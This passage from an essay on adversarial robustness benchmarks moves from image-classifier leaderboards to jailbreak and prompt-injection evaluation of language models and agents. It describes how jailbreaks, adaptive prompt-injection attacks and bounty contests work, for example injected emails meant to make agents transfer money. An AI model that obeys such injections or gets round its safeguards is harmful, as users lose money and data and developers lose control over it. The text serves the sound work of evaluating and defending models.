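The other 19.1% of respondents did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, since few systems set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need. This reasoning understates how useful the attacks are, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Such an attack would fit the limits of at least 24% of these systems.

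The 4.1% figure matters more, because RobustBench assumes an attacker with full access to the model, and about one system in 25 gives outsiders that access. But the respondents, recruited partly through personal contacts and LinkedIn, were reporting the access their companies permit, which excludes theft. A white-box test also covers weaker attackers, but a defence can fail it and still be good enough against someone who sees only the outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues think such defences have value because attackers with limited knowledge are more common.

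One of their case studies describes Facebook's spam filter, which relies partly on such limits. Its first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on sending many queries. Deep learning is most effective in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer, but a robust accuracy figure covers at most one of them.

### One training method, one family of networks

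Croce and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best entries in their ℓp rankings were all variants of adversarial training with PGD. The improvements came from extra data, stopping training early and averaging the network's weights over time. Every model they offered for download was a variation on the ResNet design.

The dominance of adversarial training is weak evidence that RobustBench's entry rules discouraged other research, a risk its maintainers had warned about. Adversarial training had already outlasted most of its rivals before RobustBench existed, so it would have ranked at the top under fair rules too. The rules don't favour ResNets either, and the maintainers said they were ready to add any other architecture.

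The leaderboard may still influence how people present new ideas. Wang's final layer, from 2026, started from an observation about a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Under a very small ℓ∞ attack, the network kept much more of its accuracy when it assigned each image to the class with the nearest average features than when it used the standard last layer. This effect could have been studied on its own, but the paper's main experiments add the layer to models that already lead the rankings. That is the quickest way to get a competitive score, and it means that even an unusual idea is presented as an addition to adversarial training.

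### Do the gains carry beyond the ball?

If training for the ℓ∞ ranking made models robust in general, a narrow competition would do little harm. Croce and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They tested their collection of models on CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected test set), CINIC-10 (which takes images from other sources) and corrupted images. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on all three. Models that had resisted AutoAttack well on the original images also resisted it well on the new ones under the same perturbation limit.

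That is encouraging for new pictures but less so for new attacks, because the perturbation ball was the same. Models with higher robust accuracy are also often more accurate on ordinary pictures, so part of the first result may be due to their being better classifiers in general. Other properties got worse. Many ℓ∞ models are poor at detecting pictures that belong to none of their classes. Their stated confidence also differed from their actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary model, though rescaling the scores removed most of this gap.

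In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA to test models against changes they had not met in training. The set of attacks includes four new ones. They found that existing defences offered little robustness to these unforeseen attacks, and that ℓ∞ tests gave a narrow picture of this kind of robustness.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, turned the same idea into a leaderboard. They ran nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts, warping and ℓp changes, at 20 strengths each on 16 defended models. To combine the results, they compare each model with the best available specialist:

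competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy under an attack) / (best accuracy any model achieves under that attack)

A model that keeps 30% accuracy under a warping attack, where a model trained for warping keeps 60%, scores 50. Dai and colleagues report both the average over all 180 combinations and the worst case. The averages show progress, but in the worst case all 16 models did worse than random guessing, which no attacker can affect because guessing ignores the image. The result is harsh partly by design, because one very strong setting among the 180 is enough to give a model a low worst-case score.

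Scionis and colleagues made a less demanding comparison, using only three norms and one conventional budget for each. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images per model. An ℓ1 budget of 12 is just enough for an attacker to turn four black pixels white.

| CIFAR-10 model | Trained against | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | ℓ∞ | 10.3% | 70.9% | 67.8% |
| Rade, first model | ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
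| Rade, second model | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Maini | all three | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The two Rade models come from the same source and have the same architecture. The one trained against ℓ∞ scores 13.5 points higher than the other on the main leaderboard's test, but 11.4 points lower under ℓ2 and 37.8 points lower under ℓ1. Somebody who doesn't know what the attacker will do should probably prefer the other model, although the main leaderboard ranks it lower.

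The full results also show that progress in the ℓ∞ ranking carries over to ℓ2 but brings essentially no improvement under ℓ1, where an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. Eleven of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models score between 51% and 68% at 8/255. The two best of these score about 71% under ℓ2, and the two weakest about 59%. Under ℓ1, all eleven score between 4.7% and 16.5%, and the second-weakest model in the ℓ∞ ranking scores highest.

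*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 23.5-point gap between leading models' average and worst-case robustness across several norms. Some gap is inevitable, because the lowest of several scores can't exceed their average, and its size depends on which attacks the tester includes. The paper is the work of one independent researcher, but the figure is not surprising, since Cui's model averages 49.7% over the three norms in the table, 39 points above its worst result.

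### What a single budget hides

One model's accuracy can fall faster than another's as the attack budget grows, so Biggio and Roli warned against testing at a single budget. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget, but the leaderboards still use only one point on it.

Scionis and colleagues estimate the curve with minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest change to each picture that causes a misclassification. One set of attacks therefore gives an estimate for every budget. If the smallest changes found for four pictures are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy is at most 75% at a budget of 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 10/255.

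The Defense Optimality Index is a way to rank models without choosing a budget. It compares each model with an imaginary defence that does as well on each image as the best real model does on that image. A model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve.

One paper calls rankings at a fixed budget highly unstable. When the ℓ2 budget varied on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two. These counts slightly overstate the problem because they cover the whole range of budgets, including tiny ones, where the order is close to that of ordinary accuracy, and huge ones, where nearly every model's accuracy is near zero.

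A more useful comparison, which their published scores allow, is between the ranking at the standard budget and the ranking by the whole curve. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the two differ greatly. Jiang's model ranks 14th at the standard budget of 0.5 but third by the whole curve, and Maini's rises from 16th to seventh. Maini's model is 12 points behind one of the leading ℓ∞-trained models at 0.5 but overtakes it at larger budgets.

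The choice of budget hardly matters under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the most widely watched ranking, where no model moves by more than two places. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models, on ImageNet, whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard budget. Accuracy at 8/255 is therefore a fair summary of these models' ℓ∞ curves. That may itself be a result of entrenchment, since models trained in similar ways against the same ball tend to lose accuracy at similar rates. A defence built on a different principle might have a curve of a different shape, and ranking it at a single budget would then be unfair.

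The choice of ranking also affects what people conclude about how robustness changes accuracy on unaltered pictures. In 2021 every highly robust ℓ∞ model on CIFAR-10 was noticeably less accurate on these pictures than an ordinary model. The best ℓ2 model, with a robust accuracy of 82.32%, classified 95.74% of them correctly, against 94.78% for an ordinary model. Extra training data may explain some of that advantage. Still, anyone who looked only at the main ranking, which used ℓ∞, would have concluded that highly robust models had to be less accurate on unaltered pictures, even though the best ℓ2 model was not.

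Concentrating on the ℓ∞ ball also made researchers very good at measuring robustness within it. On 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing, their largest set of attacks was on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ budgets. At the ℓ2 budgets it was 1.5 points stronger, and it cut one ImageNet model's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks are close to their limit because researchers have studied them so much. All the attacks in their set use gradients, so they could still fail against a model that masks its gradients.

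A test also fixes the number of steps an attack takes. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this number the "budget" and holds ε fixed. It reports tests of 42 ordinary pretrained image networks under a small ℓ2 limit. One of them, ViT-B/16, kept its correct answer on 60.1% of images after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while another lost only two points. Seventeen of the 42 lost at least 20 points, and the scores after 10 steps did not predict which ones.

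Huang and colleagues found a better predictor of later collapse in data the short attack already produces. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 3, and the gradient predicts that the best single step will cut the lead by 2. One step actually cuts it by 1.6, and ten steps cut it by 2.4. "Drift" is the 0.8 gained after the first step divided by the predicted 2, or 0.4. A large drift means the attack gained a lot by changing direction as it went, so more steps may gain more. Across the 42 networks, typical drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with later collapse, compared with −0.006 for the 10-step score.

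This is a good reason to distrust quick tests of ordinary networks, but not the leaderboard, whose models are mostly adversarially trained. When Scionis and colleagues gave their ℓ∞ attacks 12,000 passes through the network instead of 4,000, no CIFAR-10 model's accuracy at 8/255 fell by more than 0.3 points.

### The top score since 2020

Under AutoAttack, the 2017 model from Mądry's group keeps 44.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best model scored 65.88% in October 2020 and 66.58% in March 2021. The model from Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, and no known verified entry has passed it since. Wang's 76.4% in 2026 came from the shortened test. The verified score rose by about 22 points in the first three years and by about 8 in the next four.

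Bartoldson and colleagues also worked out how robust accuracy grows with the size of the model and the amount and quality of the training data. Their formulas predict that accuracy will grow slowly and level off at around 90%, close to their rough estimate of how well people would do on the same attacked pictures. They consider it impractical to get far beyond their own score by scaling alone.

A competitor can therefore expect each further point to take more and more effort, and some of the remaining errors are on pictures whose content the attack has actually changed. This strengthens the case for working on something else, but it doesn't show that the earlier effort was wasted, because even the best model still fails on a quarter of its pictures after tiny changes.

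### Did the ball win because it was measurable?

A defender of the conventions could say that they displaced nothing, because the alternatives were never ready. This is largely right for the ball, since nobody has a formula for the changes a person would accept. Unforeseen attacks are even harder to write into a rule, because once ImageNet-UA is public, a developer can train on its attacks and they are no longer unforeseen. Testing against many attacks also takes more work, since MultiRobustBench needs 180 evaluations for every model. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that realistic targets, meaning complete commercial systems open to researchers, are hard to find, which helps explain why so many researchers used benchmarks.

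Measurability doesn't explain the rest as easily. An ℓ1 ball is as exact as an ℓ∞ ball, and AutoAttack can run in either, but RobustBench ranks models only by ℓ∞ and ℓ2. A curve of accuracy over many perturbation budgets is as exact as a single point on it. Accuracy on corrupted images is easier to measure than accuracy under attack, yet in 2021 RobustBench's corruption ranking for CIFAR-10 had 15 entries, compared with 63 for ℓ∞. That comparison is imperfect because corruptions are a different problem from attacks, but the comparison between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ is between two kinds of attack.

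A likelier reason is that researchers need to compare their results with earlier ones. Someone with a new defence in 2022 could compare it with dozens of published scores at ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but very few under ℓ1. Each paper that used the common setting added another score, which gave the next researcher more reason to use it too, even if no one believed that 8/255 was the right limit. On this account, researchers kept using the ball because it was measurable, but they kept the particular norm, budget and dataset because everyone else had used them.

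To test this with better counts, someone could record the norms, budgets and datasets used in every defence paper from the main machine-learning conferences between 2017 and 2026. If the share that tested only ℓ∞ at the standard budgets was already high by mid-2020 and then stayed level, the leaderboard reflected an existing habit. If the share rose after October 2020, and rose faster for images than for malware or speech, where RobustBench has no ranking, the leaderboard probably helped to crowd out the alternatives. ICLR publishes its reviews, so the same study could count how often reviewers asked for a RobustBench score or marked papers down for testing something else.

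An experiment would be more convincing. RobustBench's maintainers already have the models, so they could add an ℓ1 score beside each ℓ∞ score. Measuring ℓ1 robustness would be no easier, but every author would have a set of scores to beat. If many more defences against ℓ1 attacks then appeared, the lack of a comparison had been holding them back.

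## Whether the same settlement can work for language models

Researchers could settle disputes about an image classifier's robustness because four conditions held. The attacker could change the image only within a fixed limit, a wrong label proved that the attack had succeeded, programs searched for attacks better than people did, and everyone could test the same unchanging copy of the model. Language models meet these conditions much less well.

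How badly fixed benchmarks and threat models fall short depends on the kind of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or a web page, hoping that a model someone else is using will read and follow them.

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that adversarial problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those involving images. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

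### An attacker without a ball

Attacks on image classifiers need a limit on how much the attacker can alter the picture, because altering it too much can change the right answer. Rando and colleagues point out that a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, since a model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the user typed. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker type anything, and some also let him retrain the model or delete parts of it. Such access would have made attacks on image classifiers uninteresting, since an attacker could simply retrain one to be useless. A jailbreak can damage the model and still succeed, as long as the model gives the attacker the information he wants.

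A rule that allows the attacker any text at all is as exact as one that limits pixel changes to 8/255, and under it the defender cannot complain that the attacker changed the input too much. But without a limit, a certificate has no bounded set of inputs to cover, and the search space is practically infinite. The rule also allows attacks that reveal nothing, such as pasting in a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user already had the passage. To exclude such attacks, someone has to judge what the output adds to the input.

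In prompt injection, the attacker is naturally limited to the places he controls, such as the body of an email, though he can write whatever he likes there. He can't change the user's request or the developer's instructions. Rando and colleagues call this attacker unbounded too, but that is true only of his wording.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Two benchmarks from early 2024 were meant to give jailbreak research common rules. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 requests that most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil, and ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Earlier papers had used at least nine different set-ups. Under the crude scoring common at the time, changing how much text the model wrote could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30%, so *HarmBench* fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments).

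*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a leaderboard built on RobustBench's code by a team that included several of RobustBench's creators. It uses 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and the harmless ones reveal models that refuse everything. Entrants state how much access the attacker has to the model. They may use inputs of any length but may not alter the developer's standing instructions or write the start of the model's reply. By default the model writes only 150 tokens, so JailbreakBench differs from Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark even on the setting they had singled out.

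Both benchmarks need a judge to decide which replies are harmful. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 replies to jailbreak attempts, and the experts agreed about 95% of the time. They added 100 harmless examples and tried six automatic judges on the whole set. Searching the reply for set phrases matched the human labels only 56% of the time, while the language models GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B each matched them just over 90% of the time. Chao and colleagues chose Llama because anyone can download it, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4. They forbid entrants to use this judge while developing an attack or defence, and may check entries by hand for false positives.

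The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges on 596 replies that people had labelled for HarmBench. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. If half of a set of replies were harmful and these rates held, the measured attack success rate would be 58% with the classifier and between 3% and 4% with the weakest chat model. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text also flipped the chat models' verdicts at least 57% of the time.

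*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four specialised judges did only slightly better than chance on replies produced under attack. People labelled 6,642 replies, all of which another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and the main test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. This made the test harder than it sounds, because it left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But papers count flagged replies as successful attacks, so errors on them directly affect the published success rates.

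A judge's errors matter more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Some attacks collect up to 10,000 replies to one request and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will flag about ten in 10,000, so the attack will almost certainly count as successful even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proposes including the definition of success in the threat model, along with the range of requests and the conditions on the attacker. The judge then estimates whether a reply meets that definition, and people can check how well it does so. On this view, a developer who claims only that a model "resists jailbreaks" hasn't stated a threat model.

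Researchers don't agree on what counts as a harmful reply, though. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Someone worried about real damage might count only instructions that would work, but Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge can't tell whether a design for a bomb is any good. Mazeika and colleagues also considered whether a search engine would have supplied the same help, and decided not to exclude every request for which it would. A better judge can't resolve this disagreement, because a defence that lets through only confident instructions that don't work fails under the labellers' definition but not under the stricter one.

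### Weaker programs and moving targets

Programs beat people at attacking image models because they could follow the gradient. Text is harder for them because words can't be changed gradually as pixels can. There is also no formula for harm, so the programs have to optimize a proxy for it. Rando and colleagues say human experts still find the worst cases. Their evidence is from 2024, and the AI agents in *Claudini* have since beaten earlier attack programs, so the experts' lead may not last.

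The first JailbreakBench results show how misleading a fixed set of attacks could be. Against Llama-2, three attacks succeeded on 0%, 0% and 3% of the requests, while a fourth, which used a template refined by hand, succeeded on 90%. On a standard test made of the first three, the model would have looked almost perfectly secure. JailbreakBench standardises the requests, the judge and the implementations of defences. Unlike RobustBench, which fixes the attack, it leaves the attacks open, because Chao and colleagues expect a good attack to differ from one defence to the next.

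*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a gradient-based attack program with one that sees only the target's output. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the gradient-based program succeeded 24.1% of the time and the other 45.2%. The more successful program uses a second language model to write its attacks. A more capable second model produced stronger attacks, but safety training sometimes made that model refuse to help. The strength of such a test therefore depends on which model writes the attacks, and that model may be replaced next year.

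The model being tested can also change. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update commercial models silently, so nobody can be sure which version a paper attacked. A model's safeguards may be hidden too. In June 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make visible the safeguards its Claude Fable 5 model applied to work on developing frontier language models, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Outsiders who test commercial models also risk having their accounts suspended, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* left such models out partly because harmful queries often led to this.

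Anyone can freeze a model with downloadable weights, which meets the condition that the target stay fixed. But an attack's score on a frozen model may be a poor guide to how well the attack works on the product that millions of people use. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5.

### Prompt injection has a referee

For prompt injection, a program can often check what the attacker achieved. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates email, banking, travel and messaging systems for AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. An agent gets one of 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and the material it reads contains an attacker's instruction, such as to send the attacker money. Pairing the tasks with the attacker's goals gives 629 cases. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether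 the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

The same code checks whether the agent finished the user's task, so a defence that stops attacks by making the agent do nothing would fail that check. Rando and colleagues list defining success among the difficulties of prompt injection, but in their discussion they accept that benchmarks of this kind measure success precisely. Their remaining objections are that the environments are artificial and that adding new tasks is expensive.

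AgentDojo came with a few ready-made attacks, and its creators said it was not meant to be a fixed test. Many developers of defences used it as one anyway. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured what this hides. Their program rewrites an injection over six rounds, and learns only whether earlier versions succeeded. These are some of its results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, compared with AgentDojo's standard hand-written attack:

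| Defence | What it does | Success of the static attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Judged by its 0.0% alone, PIGuard would have seemed to solve the problem. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so any defence tested on that model would have seemed excellent.

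A defence's score also depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive attacks when the user had spelled out exactly what to do, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document said. The same defence could therefore look about three times better on a benchmark where users give more precise instructions.

In a few cases the adaptive program did worse than the static attack because Ma and colleagues required it to produce something new. A fair score would count a case as broken if either attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does for images.

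He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a similar gap. When they compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks against each defence on Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded against defences that had looked strong on static tests. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones, which take more resources to run, on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. On a second model the gap was 11.5 points.

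He and his colleagues also presented their own defence, RETA, which trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. That is better evidence than a static score, but the people who built the defence also ran the attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* had already reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

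Two defences in the *AutoDojo* tests, CaMeL and ROPE, track where each piece of information came from and stop untrusted text from triggering a sensitive action. If the policy that sets these restrictions is correct, rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker. This is the nearest thing language models have to a certificate, and it has a similar weakness, since the guarantee covers only what the policy says. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the agent's usefulness more than any other defence did. ROPE reduced it by at most seven points, but some of the researchers who designed the test also developed ROPE, so others should repeat the result.

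*AutoDojo* is a shared program that adapts to each defence it tests, the compromise that AI agents might offer for image defences. Ma and colleagues also published the injections it found, but a developer who tests only against that list is again using a static benchmark.

### Prizes with the winning condition announced

AI companies have also tried to settle the matter by defining in advance what would count as a break and offering money for one. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such tests of a system that screens the inputs and outputs of the company's Claude model. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single "universal" jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded.

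The rule disappointed Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Like the critics of the ball, he accepted the result but thought the rules measured the wrong thing.

The second test was open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It left the classifiers unchanged, so everybody attacked the same target. Nobody passed in the first five days, but four entrants did after that.

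Three days after the contest closed, Anthropic reported that one entrant had found a universal jailbreak. Announcing the condition in advance worked to the extent that the company couldn't dismiss the attack as unrealistic. Deciding which jailbreaks were universal took more judgement. Anthropic called a second entry "borderline" because the entrant had fed in parts of one answer and adapted the approach for several questions, and it ruled that the other two did not qualify. HackerOne, which hosted the contest, used a definition that sounds stricter. Its *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently with a single input.

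The automatic grader also made mistakes. It checked whether each answer gave enough of the detail found in an answer from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have received a different result on a second run, and it regraded the two entrants who had stopped one level short. It paid $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised, and everyone who passed all eight levels received some of the money. Paying all of them may have done as much as the rules to prevent an argument.

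OpenAI sets tighter conditions. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions, each from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. By April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions and no fixed prize for using several prompts.

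The term "one prompt" is less open to dispute than "one strategy", but the number of questions still affects how hard the contest is. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question independently, it has a 33% chance of working on all five questions in one contest but only an 11% chance of working on all ten in another. An unclaimed prize would therefore be weaker evidence of robustness in the ten-question contest.

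OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme in July 2026 and raised the top prize to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company can give smaller awards at its discretion. Secrecy is sensible when a successful entry might help somebody make a weapon, but outsiders can't check the verdicts, whereas MNIST's attackers could at least read the ranking. A private bounty can therefore settle a dispute between the company and the entrant but leave it open for everybody else.

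Disputes continue when nobody has stated in advance what counts as a successful attack. Shortly after the release of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and said he had "liberated" the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak.

A second argument over Fable 5 had larger consequences, because the US government banned the model under an export control over a supposed jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who says the model refused when researchers asked it to review some code for security flaws. They then asked it to repair the code, and turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs through a long manual process. She and Willison consider it absurd to call that a jailbreak. Someone who thinks the model should never help to locate a flaw, however indirectly,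 could disagree in good faith. A published list of forbidden outcomes would have shown which side was right about what the rule forbade, but not whether the rule was wise.

### Real problems or narrow ones

Rando and colleagues respond to several objections that they are too pessimistic. The strongest is that evaluation has become difficult because researchers have finally turned to real problems. Gilmer and colleagues had complained in 2018 that the norm ball did not describe any actual attacker. Language-model researchers could have adopted a similarly artificial limit, such as allowing attackers to add only a short prefix before the request, but they mostly chose not to. Their results are less exact, but may be worth more because they concern real attackers.

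Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can output the same knowledge in many forms, and a user can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. They also reject the idea that layers of filters and secrecy are enough. They accept that these measures protect users, but think the measures keep researchers from finding out how secure the system is.

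Rando and colleagues give a weaker reply to those who see progress than their title suggests. Newer models seem harder to attack, and they concede that average failures may be declining. They say the worst case has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful text under some attack. But a jailbreak that takes a skilled person a week is less of a threat than one anyone can copy from a website, and a worst-case test that ignores effort doesn't distinguish between them. Anthropic's contest did measure effort, recording about 3,700 hours of work for four complete passes, though this doesn't prove robustness.

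For research meant to advance understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, much like the norm ball used for image classifiers. They argue that if researchers can't solve those, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. They still welcome demonstrations of obvious harm in real products, and ask only that researchers state in each paper which kind of work it is.

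Researchers may again keep working on a convenient problem because everyone's earlier scores are on it. One candidate is ReliableBench, from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which keeps the requests on which automatic judges are most consistent. This will produce less noisy scores, but according to the paper, subtle propaganda may be much harder to judge than explicit violence. If everybody adopts the easy subset, models could improve at refusing violent requests while nobody measures how they handle propaganda.

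A rule that limits jailbreaks to a short prefix would have the same strength and weakness as the perturbation ball used for image classifiers. Any user can type a short prefix, so failing the test shows that real users can jailbreak the model, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a two-paragraph prompt.

Sub-problems like those in AgentDojo are more promising. "The attacker may write in this email, and he wins if money leaves this account" is as easy to check as an image label, and it describes something a real thief would want. The field could still become entrenched in a narrow set of tasks, since AgentDojo has only four environments and 27 attacker goals. He and colleagues left defences such as CaMeL out of their comparison because they thought a reliable comparison needs tasks that the agent can't do well without relying on untrusted text, and in which that reliance exposes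 it to attack. If the standard tasks rarely require this, a defence that ignores untrusted text will look better than it should. The maintainers could reduce the problem by replacing some tasks every year and reporting separate scores for precise and vague requests.

### An experiment on both kinds of attack

The main uncertainty about prompt injection is whether a fixed adaptive program finds the attacks that people find. A blind comparison like the one suggested for image models could test this. Researchers would install a dozen defences on agents with frozen open weights, and publish the attacker's access, the number of attempts allowed and the code that decides success. Several paid expert teams would compete with the program on the original tasks and on new ones the defenders had never seen.

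If the teams rarely beat the program by more than a few points, a public leaderboard could do for agents roughly what RobustBench did for image classifiers. If the teams broke defences against which the program had almost never succeeded, a good score would only justify hiring the teams to test a defence further. A defence that held on the old tasks but failed on the new ones would suggest that defences were being fitted to the benchmark, as image defences were fitted to the norm ball.

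Before a fixed benchmark can settle disputes over jailbreaks, researchers need to test whether judges agree on which replies are harmful. Two panels of subject experts could apply the same written definition of harm to the same few thousand replies, including many doubtful ones. In JailbreakBench, three experts agreed about 95% of the time, which is enough to tell a model that fails on 60% of requests from one that fails on 20%, but not to rank two models that both fail on about 3%. If the panels agreed no more often than that on the doubtful replies, stating the rules in advance could still expose bad defences, but it could not settle which of the good ones was best.
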